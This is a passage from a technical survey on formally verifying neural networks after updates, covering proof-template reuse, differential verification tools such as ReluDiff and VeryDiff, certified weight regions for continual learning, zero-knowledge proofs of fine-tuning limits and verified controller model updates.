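Fischer and colleagues kept the network fixed. FANC, which Ugare, Singh and Misailovic introduced in 2022, applies templates to approximate versions of a network, such as quantised ones. The verifier must prove an old template again for the new network's later layers before relying on it, but one such proof can then serve hundreds of queries. FANC works for properties that involve many related queries, such as patches, changes to a few pixels, and rotations. It relies on incomplete verifiers, so unlike IVAN it may neither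 prove nor disprove a property. Its developers have also extended reuse to randomized smoothing, which gives statistical guarantees.

### When templates save time

Templates take time to build and compare, so they can slow verification down. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speed-up S:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

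The network has L layers, each taking time ν to analyse. The m templates are at layer k, and there are r queries. Building one template takes λ times as long as verifying one query, and η is now the time needed to compare a query with one template. The match rate ρ is the share of queries that fit inside a template.

The two terms added to the 1 are the overhead, and the last term is the saving. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template is at layer 2 and the overhead is 0.1. If 90% of queries match, the saving is 0.9 × 5/7, or 0.64, and verification is about 2.2 times as fast as without templates. If 5% match, the saving is only 0.04 and verification takes 6% longer. The break-even match rate is 14%.

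Matching a template at an earlier layer saves more work, because the verifier can skip more layers. In an L-layer network, a template at layer k can speed up verification by at most a factor of L/k, even with no overhead and a match rate of 100%. But match rates are usually lower in early layers, so whoever sets up the verifier has to choose a layer that balances the savings against the match rate.

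### Why some networks defeat templates

Das and colleagues attribute low match rates to unstable neurons, which are neurons whose range straddles zero. A neuron that is unstable for a query is also unstable for any template that contains the query, so a template that covers many queries has all of their unstable neurons.

This is harmless if the queries share the same unstable neurons. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each of ten queries makes 15 of them unstable. A template for all ten queries could have as few as 15 unstable neurons if they are the same each time, but must have at least 150 if they are different every time. Each unstable neuron makes the bounds looser, so the verifier probably couldn't prove a template with 150 of them safe. Using more templates would help, but would also add overhead.

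Das and colleagues measured the effect by counting the jointly stable neurons, those that are stable in at least a given share of the queries. They trained twelve classifiers, six on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, using different training methods. For each of 100 images per network, they generated 1,000 queries that changed between 1 and 30 pixels.

In most cases, layers with few jointly stable neurons also had low match rates. The first layer was usually the worst, and later layers were better. Networks trained to be provably robust generally had higher match rates than those trained normally.

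Two of the CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions. They had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers but still matched few queries. Joint stability is necessary for templates to work well but not sufficient, because two ranges can both be entirely positive without one lying inside the other.

### Deciding when to use templates

FastCert, the tool Das and colleagues built from these findings, tests the templates before using them. For each image, it builds one, two or four templates at each candidate layer and tries them on 200 sample queries. It keeps a layer only if the match rate is high enough for the formula to predict a saving. If no layer qualifies, it verifies everything without templates.

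They compared FastCert with an earlier fixed policy that always puts one template at layers 2 and 3. The task was to show that changing any three pixels leaves the classification the same. Each network had 750,000 queries from ten images. Three of the results show how much depends on the network:

| Classifier | Time without templates | Fixed policy: matched | Fixed policy: speed-up | FastCert: matched | FastCert: speed-up |
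|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained to be provably robust to patches | 6,309 s | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples | 5,166 s | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5,071 s | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

For the first classifier, the fixed policy cut the time to about 3,300 seconds and FastCert cut it to about 3,000. For the last classifier, no query matched, so the fixed policy added overhead without saving any time and took about 5,600 seconds. By the formula, that overhead is roughly 11% of the normal verification time, since 1/1.11 is about 0.90. FastCert found no useful layer, so it added only the time it took to sample. In the middle row, the fixed policy had chosen the wrong layers for the network.

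Across 48 combinations of network, query generator and type of bound, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. It was faster in 46, equal in one and slightly slower in one. Where templates couldn't help, it lost an average of 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the fixed policy.

None of these experiments changed a network's weights. Fine-tuning could change the match rate by making different neurons unstable, so a layer that worked well for the old version may be a poor choice for the new one. Repeating FastCert's sampling after each update would detect this. The 200 samples would add little work when there are 75,000 queries per image, but they would be a much larger share of the work for a patch property with 729 queries.

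## Proving that the new network behaves like the old one

An incremental verifier such as IVAN must re-prove each property for the new weights. Differential verification instead compares the two networks and proves that their outputs differ by at most a small ε for every input in a set. Any guarantee that the old network met with a large enough margin then also holds for the new one on those inputs. As in regression verification, the old version can also serve as the reference when there is no specification. Teuber, Kern and colleagues note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) that agreement between two networks is comparatively easy to specify.

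### Why subtracting two sets of bounds fails

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the results, the obvious approach, can greatly overestimate how much the networks differ. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows that this happens even with one-line functions. Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.1x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs never differ by more than 0.1, but subtracting the separate ranges, −2 to 2 and −2.1 to 2.1, gives −4.1 to 4.1. That range includes cases where x is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, although both always receive the same input.

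The same problem arises when comparing two identical networks. Interval arithmetic gave the earlier two-neuron network an output range of 0 to 2. Subtracting that range from itself gives a range of −2 to 2 for the difference between two copies of the network, although the true difference is zero.

A verifier can also join the two networks into one larger network that takes a single input and outputs the difference between their outputs. Both networks then receive the same input, but the verifier loses this information wherever it has to approximate an unstable neuron. Paulsen and colleagues joined two copies of the same network and ran two leading verifiers of the time on the combined network. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly can't prove the copies equal however long it runs. Their tool, ReluDiff, took less than a second.

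### Bounding the difference layer by layer

Let x be the values that enter a layer of the old network, x′ the values that enter the same layer of the new one, and Δ = x′ − x. The old layer computes Wx + b and the new one W′x′ + b′. Adding and subtracting W′x gives the difference d between them:

d = W′x′ + b′ − Wx − b
= W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b)
= W′Δ + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b)

The term W′Δ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two terms add the difference that this layer's own changes introduce. The verifier still needs bounds on x, but it multiplies them by the change in the weights. If that change is small, loose bounds on x only slightly loosen the bound on the difference.

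Next comes the ReLU. Write z for the old neuron's input and z′ = z + d for the new one's. Each neuron can be active, inactive or unstable over the input set, which gives nine cases:

| Old neuron | New neuron | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 |
| active | active | d |
| inactive | active | z′ |
| active | inactive | −z |
| inactive | unstable | ReLU(z′) |
| unstable | inactive | −ReLU(z) |
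| active | unstable | the larger of −z and d |
| unstable | active | the smaller of z′ and d |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d |

The last row holds because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. If the networks are identical, d is zero at every neuron, so a single pass proves they agree.

In the two-neuron example, fine-tuning changed the second neuron from z₂ = −x to z₂ = −1.1x, with x between −1 and 1. Both networks receive the same input, so Δ starts at zero. The first neuron's weight stayed the same, so its difference is also zero. The second neuron's difference is d = (−1.1 + 1)x = −0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Both versions are unstable, so the difference after ReLU also lies between −0.1 and 0.1, as does the difference in the output.

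Separate analysis gives 0 to 2 for the old output and 0 to 2.1 for the new one, so the difference could be anything from −2 to 2.1. The differential bound is about twenty times tighter and took no splitting. It isn't exact, because it allows negative differences even though the new output is never below the old one.

### How a guarantee carries over

The old proof showed that the old network's output never exceeds 1, and the property allows at most 1.5. The new network's output is at most 0.1 higher than the old one's, so it never exceeds 1.1 and the property still holds.

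If the margin is too small, this argument doesn't show whether the new network satisfies the property. Suppose training had changed the weight to −0.3. The differential bound would be 0.7, so the argument would show only that the new output is at most 1.7. The output actually never exceeds 1, so the new network is as safe as the old one, but it differs too much for the old guarantee to carry over.

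A classifier's margin is the winning class's lead over the others. If every score moves by at most ε, the margin can shrink by up to 2ε, because the winning score may fall while a rival's rises. The scores of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks range from −0.5 to 0.5, and Paulsen and colleagues tested them with ε = 0.05. An old decision would therefore be guaranteed to carry over only if its margin was more than 0.1, a tenth of the whole range. This guarantee would also need a bound on every score, whereas ReluDiff bounds only one.

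Branch and bound stops working on a case as soon as its bound meets the requirement, so a finished proof may show almost no margin even if the network has plenty. To leave a margin for later updates, a developer could prove a stricter limit at the start, such as 1.2 instead of 1.5.

Differences also add up over a series of updates. If each version differs from the last by up to 0.1, five updates can use up a margin of 0.5. The developer can delay this by comparing each new version with the original, but once the two differ by more than the margin allows, the developer has to verify the property from scratch.

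### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff expresses its bounds as formulas in the inputs where it can, and splits the input set when the bounds are too loose. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 49 networks whose weights they had reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the other verifiers proved more than 413. For one ACAS Xu property on 42 networks, ReluDiff took under a minute and checked about 66,000 pieces of the input set, while ReluVal took more than six hours and checked over 66 million.

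At many unstable neurons, however, ReluDiff replaces the formula with fixed numbers, so later layers can't use the connection to the input. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, keep a sloping bound instead. If d lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the difference after ReLU is at most

(d − l) · u / (u − l).

This is still a formula in d, and a matching one bounds the difference from below. In the two-neuron example, the upper bound is 0.05 − 0.05x, whereas ReluDiff would store only 0.1. NeuroDiff also gives the difference at some unstable neurons its own symbol. If a later layer adds and subtracts the same difference, the symbols cancel, which removes part of the error.

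NeuroDiff's developers compare the methods on a small network with two hidden layers, whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the change in output |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds and symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The gain was largest when the permitted difference was small. With ε = 0.01 on one ACAS Xu property, NeuroDiff verified all 42 networks in 14 seconds, while an upgraded ReluDiff verified 35 in almost four hours.

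Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents each set of values as a zonotope, in which every value is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms between −1 and 1. The zonotope for the difference between the two networks reuses the noise terms from each network's zonotope, so errors can still cancel in later layers. On problems both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster than NeuroDiff by a median factor of 43 for ACAS Xu and 4.5 for MNIST.

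VeryDiff also beat α,β-CROWN, which worked on the joined network. VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster on ACAS Xu, and on MNIST it proved 352 pairs equivalent, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. Teuber and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on a single processor thread, and much of its usual speed comes from a GPU.

Related tools compare two runs of one network to show that similar inputs always give similar outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) does this with VeryDiff's zonotopes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits cases on whether the difference between paired neurons is positive or negative. On 817 problems, this solved more and ran faster than splitting on single neurons. VeryDiff splits only the input set,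 so a similar technique might also help when comparing two versions of a network.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Teuber and colleagues compare three definitions of equivalence over an input set:

- **ε-equivalence:** the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε for every input.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** both networks choose the same class for every input.
- **Confidence-based equivalence:** both networks choose the same class for every input on which the old network's confidence is at least δ.

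Proving either of the first two is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network. To see where differential bounds help in practice, Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without them. They produced the new networks by pruning, which removes neurons, and retrained some of them afterwards. The table gives the number of problems on which VeryDiff proved equivalence:

| Equivalence | Networks | With differential bounds | Without |
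|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ACAS Xu, pruned | 150 | 149 |
| ε | MNIST, pruned | 352 | 23 |
| ε | MNIST, pruned and retrained | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 | MNIST, pruned | 885 | 895 |
| Top-1 | MNIST, pruned and retrained | 1,401 | 1,433 |
| Confidence-based | particle jets, pruned and retrained | 77 | 73 |
| Confidence-based | rice grains, pruned | 236 | 200 |
| Confidence-based | rice grains, pruned and retrained | 347 | 339 |

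Differential bounds helped a great deal with ε-equivalence on MNIST but slightly hurt with top-1 equivalence, because top-1 equivalence includes inputs on which the old network's two best classes are almost tied. On those inputs, even a tiny difference between the networks could change the top class, so a bound on the difference adds computation time without settling whether the networks agree.

A confidence threshold removes the near-ties. Classifiers usually convert scores to confidences with the softmax function, which makes each confidence proportional to e raised to the score. If the top class has a confidence of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ, so the top score leads by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). This guaranteed lead is zero at 50% confidence and about 2.2 at 90%, where the predicted class cannot change if every score moves by less than about 1.1.

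Differential bounds sometimes made these confidence-based proofs hundreds of times faster. The particle-jet networks classify collision debris for CERN's Large Hadron Collider and must be small enough to respond in real time. For one of them, VeryDiff proved equivalence at 90% confidence in 300 seconds. Without differential bounds, it had covered 19% of the input set after ten minutes.

### How much change the method can absorb

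Cutting a weight from 32 to 16 bits usually changes it by less than a thousandth of its value, so the results for ReluDiff and NeuroDiff are weak evidence about fine-tuning. The retrained networks are a better test because gradient descent changed their weights. On the retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence for 484 of 3,200 problems and found counterexamples for 310. It left the other three-quarters undecided after two minutes each. Even this retraining was meant to recover the old accuracy rather than teach the network something new.

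On the rice networks, differential bounds gave a median speed-up of more than 100-fold when the weight changes added up to less than 20, and the speed-up shrank as the changes grew. Networks with four hidden layers gained less than those with two, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer.

Pruning can also leave the two networks with different shapes. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) make the shapes match by adding dummy neurons that always output zero. They also argue that ε-equivalence is too strict, since one rare input can break it. They instead require the outputs to be close on a stated share of inputs, which lets a developer distinguish a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. This is useful for judging compression, but it can't carry over a guarantee about every input, because the inputs on which the networks differ may be the dangerous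 ones.

Until recently there was no standard way to state a property of two networks. VNN-LIB, the language most verifiers use for specifications, allowed only one network, so developers had to merge both into a single file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging stops verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of a network, and that nobody deploys the merged file. Version 2.0 lets a specification name several networks and declare that two of them are equal or have the same structure. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools in the 2026 competition could handle most specifications in the new format. A verifier that can read such a specification may still lack differential bounds.

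### When the update is supposed to change something

Developers usually retrain a network to change its behavior. If the old version misclassifies some images and the new one classifies them correctly, top-1 equivalence is false on any set that contains those images. A check against the old version therefore rejects corrections as well as new errors, as it does for programs.

Teuber and colleagues think top-1 equivalence usually cannot hold over large input sets, even after pruning, which is supposed to preserve behaviour. Confidence-based equivalence is more lenient because it allows the new network to choose a different class wherever the old one had low confidence. Even so, VeryDiff found counterexamples to it for 1,427 of the 1,600 particle-jet problems. Some of those networks had lost half their accuracy to pruning, so they should not have passed. The definition also requires the new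 network to repeat any mistake that the old one made with high confidence.

One reply is to require equivalence only on a protected region of inputs, where the old behaviour is known to be good, and to let the network change elsewhere. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) does this for quantisation. It assumes that the original network is safe and requires the quantised network to give the same class around a chosen set of inputs. A search program proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier looks for an input in the protected region on which the two networks disagree. If it finds one, the next proposal must match the original network on that input. The loop ends when the verifier finds no disagreement, or fails if even the largest permitted number of bits isn't enough.

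To carry over a guarantee, the new network has to be close to the old one only on the inputs the guarantee covers. For example, one ACAS Xu property covers only situations with an intruder directly ahead, so an update could change the advice in every other situation without affecting that guarantee.

Choosing the region is harder when nobody has written a specification. Small boxes around known images are easy to define, but Teuber and colleagues cite criticism that these boxes don't correspond to anything meaningful. The boxes also leave almost all possible images uncovered. If the developer can state what the network must do in the region, verifying the new version directly is less restrictive than proving equivalence, because it accepts every safe change, not only small ones. Proving equivalence is then worthwhile mainly if it is much easier.

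Training the network on inputs outside the region can also change its protected behaviour, because the same weights produce the outputs inside and outside it. A check after training can detect this, but the developer then has to discard the update or train again.

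## Certifying a region of permitted updates in advance

If a developer checks an update only after training, the update may fail verification, which wastes the training. The developer can avoid this by first proving that every weight setting in a region meets the specification, then keeping later training inside that region. The proof then covers every network this training produces, whatever the data or algorithm.

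Wei and Liu's weight intervals are a simple region of this kind. They made each interval five times as wide as the largest change they expected in one training step, which was enough for a few steps. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead search for the largest region they can certify, to give later training as much freedom as possible.

### Locally invariant domains

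They call such a region a locally invariant domain. If θ is the current setting of all the weights, a locally invariant domain is a connected set T of settings that contains θ and satisfies

E[ℓ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here ℓ measures how badly the network with weights θ′ handles an input x whose correct answer is y, E is the average over the task's data, and δ is the highest average allowed. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, and δ is 0.1, then every network in T is at least 90% accurate on the task.

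The guarantee holds for any final weights in T, however the update was produced, even if an attacker chose the new training data. The definition includes no requirement for the new task, so T may contain no network that does that task well. The set containing only θ also qualifies if the current network is good enough, but it permits no change.

A limit on the average is weaker than the guarantees in earlier sections, which covered every input in a set. A network in T may still get a dangerous input wrong if it does well on the rest. The same method can handle a requirement on every input, but the verifier then has to bound the output over ranges of inputs and weights together, which makes the bounds looser.

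### A region for one neuron

Suppose a neuron computes h = ReLU(wx + b), where x lies between 0 and 2, and h must never exceed 3. With the current weights, w = 0.5 and b = 0, the highest output is 1.

If w can move by up to r in either direction and b by up to s, the output is highest when x = 2 and w and b are at the top of their intervals. It is then 2(0.5 + r) + s, or 1 + 2r + s, so the region is safe exactly when 2r + s ≤ 2. The region's area is 4rs, which is largest under this constraint at r = 0.5 and s = 1. The largest safe region therefore lets w range from 0 to 1 and b from −1 to 1.

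Suppose training now gives w = 1.4 and b = 0.6, which could produce an output of 3.4. The developer moves each weight to the nearest value in its interval, giving w = 1 and b = 0.6, so the output can't exceed 2.6. This step, called projection, takes only a comparison or two per weight when the region is made of intervals.

Projection also changes some updates that were safe. With w = 1.4 and b = −0.2, the output never exceeds 2.6, but w is outside its interval. The largest region is not always the most useful one. A region with r = 0.9 and s = 0.2 has only about a third of its area but would have allowed this update.

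### Searching for a large region

A real network has too many weights to solve for the intervals by hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. **Bound propagation.** Every weight gets an interval. For each example, interval arithmetic gives the range of every neuron, layer by layer, at no more than four times the cost of running the network normally. The worst case for a classifier is the lowest possible score for the right class together with the highest possible score for every other class.
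2. **Primal-dual search.** The algorithm widens the intervals by gradient steps and charges a penalty λ for exceeding the limit. It raises λ while the bound breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. For the neuron above, one can maximise log r + log s + λ(2 − 2r − s), and the search settles at r = 0.5, s = 1 and λ = 1.
3. **Final certificate.** Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient steps can't follow, so the search uses the average probability of the right class instead. It may also stop slightly outside the limit. The algorithm therefore bounds the true accuracy over the finished region, and only this last calculation counts as proof. A statistical correction, such as Hoeffding's inequality, extends the result from the sampled examples to the whole task.
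4. **Projection.** Later training can use any algorithm, as long as it moves the weights back into the region after each step.

A poor search makes the region smaller than necessary, but it can't make an unsafe region pass the final check.

In one test by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the regions that worked best for the next task appeared early in the search, long before growth stopped. Later steps mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. They therefore save several regions during the search and let later training choose among them.

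### What the network can still learn

They tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A small convolutional network learns the tasks one after another. In the hardest version, it has to distinguish all the digits seen so far without being told which pair an image comes from. Over 100 runs, the method's average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that give no guarantee.

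The guarantee can leave little room for learning, however. In a separate test of the hardest version, an ordinary region allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. Fixing some weights completely leaves more of the permitted error for the others, so the researchers tried several ways of choosing which weights to fix:

| How they chose the fixed weights | Share fixed | Accuracy on the second task |
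|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 0% | 20% |
| By importance to the first task | 5% | 39% |
| By importance to the second task, estimated from sample data | 82.5% | 73% |

The results varied a lot between runs, and fixing 95% of the weights in the last row reduced accuracy to 7% or less. The best result also required a preview of the next task. If the preview is wrong, the region lets the wrong weights change, but the guarantee on the first task still holds.

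For Split-CIFAR, which does the same with photographs, they trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the first task and then updated only its last layer. When each task was to decide whether a picture showed an animal, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, although its certified minimum was lower than the measured accuracy of the uncertified methods. When the network had to distinguish between all the classes, every method did badly.

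The tests with language models also changed only one layer. Five existing models each turned the texts into lists of numbers, which a linear layer used to classify each text as hateful or not. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained this layer on one collection of comments, certified a region, and then updated the layer on each of five other collections. They did the same for a classifier that labelled texts as positive, neutral or negative, trained on English and updated on other languages. In both cases they certified useful minimum accuracies on the original data, though this sometimes lowered accuracy on the new data. The language models themselves never changed, so these results don't show that the method can certify changes to them.

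The bounds are pessimistic even for a single layer. They assume the worst weights in the region separately for each example, but one network can't have the worst weights for every example at once.

On two Split-MNIST tasks, ordinary training took 16 seconds and the certified method took 43. The search for the region took 13 of those 43 seconds, and constrained training took most of the rest.

### Why the early layers freeze

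An interval on an early weight widens the range of values that every later layer receives. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs with weights of magnitude about 0.05, and each input has a range 0.01 wide. The neuron's range is then 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 wide, five times as wide as each input's. After four such layers, the range is 625 times as wide. In a real network many of these variations would cancel, but interval arithmetic adds them all.

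Uncertainty in the last layer isn't amplified this way, so the search gives late weights wide intervals and early weights very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to become effectively frozen. But training may need to change those layers in particular, since they usually changed the most in Wei and Liu's experiments.

Guarantees are weaker for changes inside a language model. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) examines LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The paper gives bounds on whether a model will forget particular facts after 40 or 80 training steps, but proves them only for a linear approximation of the model. The bounds held for the real model on most facts and failed on some whose predicted change was large.

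A designer can sometimes build a component so that a property holds whatever its weights are. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves this for a monotonicity property of one kind of layer. The safe region is then the whole space of permitted parameters, so no update needs checking. This works only for properties that the design can enforce.

### How successive tasks use up the region

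To protect both tasks after the network learns a second one, the developer certifies a second region around the new weights and keeps only its overlap with the first. If the first region lets a weight range from 0 to 1 and the second from 0.7 to 1.5, the overlap is 0.7 to 1. The overlap always contains the current weights, because training stayed inside the first region and the second is built around the weights it produced. But as tasks are added, the overlap can only shrink or stay the same.

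*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which builds these nested regions directly. For each task, it trains the centres of the weight intervals inside the previous region. It then shrinks the intervals from the widest that fit until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. In one example, the network was 95.3% accurate on the first task and the share was 95%, so later training could never push accuracy on that task's training data below about 90.5%.

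Raising the share strengthens the guarantee but shrinks the region faster. In the experiment, first-task accuracy stayed above 90% even with a share of only 5%, so the worst case can be much worse than what usually happens.

InterContiNet reached 98.9% accuracy on Split-MNIST after all five tasks when it was given the current task. Without that information, and with all ten digits to distinguish, it reached 40.7%. A method without guarantees that imitates the old network's outputs reached 49.4%, and training on all the digits together gave 98.5%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from learning the tasks in sequence rather than from the guarantee.

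Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their own search took 13 seconds, while InterContiNet's took 52. They also found InterContiNet numerically unstable and noted that its published learning rates range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000.

A developer who has stored examples from every earlier task can use them to certify a new region around the current weights, instead of staying within the shrinking overlap. The new region may extend in directions that the old one excluded. On the hardest version of Split-MNIST, this approach with 15,000 stored examples gave better results than a leading method that also reuses old data. However, it amounts to certifying the network again, and 15,000 images is a quarter of the MNIST training set.

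### Covering every dangerous state

Good average accuracy isn't enough for a robot. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certify regions for networks that choose actions. One of their tests is Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. They list every position from which some move could lead into a hole, and certify a region in which the network's preferred move is safe at all of these positions.

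The certificate tests whether the M safe moves at a position have a combined probability above M/(M + 1). If they do, at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe moves have a combined probability below 1/(M + 1), so the most probable move is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues then trained the agent on a second 4 × 4 grid with the holes in different places, and tested it again on the first:

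| Training on the second grid | First grid: dangerous positions handled safely | First grid: attempts without a fall | First grid: attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| Inside the certified region | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three agents learned to cross the second grid every time. On an 8 × 8 grid, the certified agent did slightly worse than the others on the new task.

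The region preserves only the properties in the specification. In another game, the certified agent stayed safe on the old task, but its score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. The certificate also doesn't show that the agent is safe on the new grid, where the holes are in different places. The method needs a finite list of dangerous states, which a robot with continuous sensor readings doesn't have.

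### Proving that somebody else's update obeys a limit

Developers can project their own updates. If another company fine-tunes the model and keeps the weights secret, the original developer or an auditor needs evidence that the update stayed within the agreed limits. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, provide this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the new weights without disclosing them, and proves that the change from the original model obeys one of these limits:

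- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** the matrix of changes is a sum of at most r products of a column and a row, as LoRA produces.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights changed.

The protocol checks the rank by encoding the matrices as polynomials and comparing them with the claimed sum at a random point. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

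Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2 after LoRA fine-tuning. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight changes. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so a real system's times may differ.

The norm proof looks less reliable. It adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, does this 40 times, and accepts the update if every total is below a threshold. With the reported settings, the paper's formula puts the threshold at about 4.4 times the permitted norm, so an update 50% over the permitted norm should pass about seven times in eight. This conflicts with the reported experiment, in which Shang and colleagues' prototype rejected 498 of 500 such updates.

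Even a perfect certificate of this kind would prove only the size or form of a change. In the two-neuron network from earlier, changing the second weight from −1 to −1.6 broke the property, even though the update changed only one weight, had rank one and had a norm of 0.6. Changing the same weight from −1 to 0 is a larger update by norm, but it keeps the output at 1 or below. Shang and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend also testing the model's behaviour.

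Other cryptographic proofs cover the training process, but a model trained correctly on approved data can still violate a property that held before the update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a model came from a declared training program and a fixed dataset, taking 17 to 31 seconds per training step. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that each step of LoRA training was computed correctly.

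If every update below a certain size has already been certified as safe, proving that an update is below that size also proves that it is safe. Ugare and colleagues derived such a limit on the norm of last-layer changes. To carry over the old guarantee, the company would prove that its last-layer change was below this limit and that every other layer was unchanged.

For changes to more layers, Shang and colleagues suggest using a constant L such that a change of norm ε moves the output by at most Lε. This bound must be smaller than the old proof's margin. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) seeks such a bound for controllers with some weights removed. These bounds can be very conservative.

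A norm proof is poorly suited to a locally invariant domain made of intervals, because a norm limit keeps every permitted update inside the domain only if it is no larger than the distance from the current weights to the nearest edge. A single weight in an early layer that can barely change would therefore reduce the permitted norm to almost zero. Separate limits for each layer would help. So would a proof that each weight lies in its own interval, but Shang and colleagues' three protocols don't provide one.

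Proofs that the company followed the training procedure could be used in a similar way. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses sets containing every model that training could produce if up to k training examples were replaced. If such a set lay inside a certified region, a proof that the procedure was followed would also prove that the resulting model was safe.

### Changed physical models that arrive with a proof

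A controller's guarantee depends on a model of the physical system, which engineers may also have to change. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) keep the equations of motion, the control program, the safety property and a machine-checked proof together. A verification-preserving model update changes the equations and the program, and adapts the proof so that it remains valid.

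A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate B needs a distance of more than v²/(2B) to stop before an obstacle. At 20 metres per second with B = 8 m/s², that is 25 metres. If engineers measure the brakes and find that B is only 5 m/s², the distance becomes 40 metres. The update substitutes the measured value for B in the equations, the controller and the proof. The proof still works because it was written with B as a symbol, so it already covered a range of braking rates, much as a certified region covers a range of weights.

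Other updates need new reasoning. For example, if a previously stationary obstacle may now move in a circle, the update adds equations for its motion, requires the controller to stay clear of the whole circle, and adds steps to the proof.

Engineers may not know in advance which model is right. Fulton and Platzer's system therefore starts with several verified models and allows only actions that are safe under all of them. The system discards any model that an observation contradicts, which usually allows more actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if at least one starting model is accurate. In a simulation of cruise control where an unknown factor altered the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204.

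The theorem doesn't apply if none of the starting models is accurate. Fulton and Platzer never verify what the system has learned. The learned part can change after every step without a new proof, because a separate check blocks any action that isn't shown to be safe under the remaining models.

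## Training networks so that each version can be checked

Certified regions limit what an update may change. A developer can instead train the network so that each version takes less computation to verify, since the amount of computation depends on the weights.

The network y = ReLU(ax) − ReLU(bx), where x lies between 1 and 2 and neither weight is negative, outputs (a − b)x. It therefore computes y = x both when a = 3 and b = 2 and when a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 3 and b = 2, interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 3 and 6 and the second between 2 and 4, so the computed range for y is −1 to 4. With a = 1 and b = 0, the computed range is the exact one, 1 to 2. If the specification requires y ≤ 3, one pass of interval arithmetic can prove it only for the second pair of weights.

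Both networks have the same ordinary training loss because their outputs are identical. But the computed range has width a + b, so a loss that includes the range is lower for the simpler weights.

### Interval-bound training

Certified training adds a provable bound to the loss in this way. The standard version for image classifiers, interval bound propagation (IBP), works as follows:

1. Each training image becomes a box, with the image at its centre and a radius of ε for every pixel.
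2. A layer with weights W and constants b moves the centre c to Wc + b. It multiplies the radius by |W|, the same weights with their minus signs removed.
3. ReLU applies to the lower and upper ends of each interval separately.
4. At the output, the algorithm computes the usual loss from the worst-case scores: the lowest for the right class and the highest for the others.

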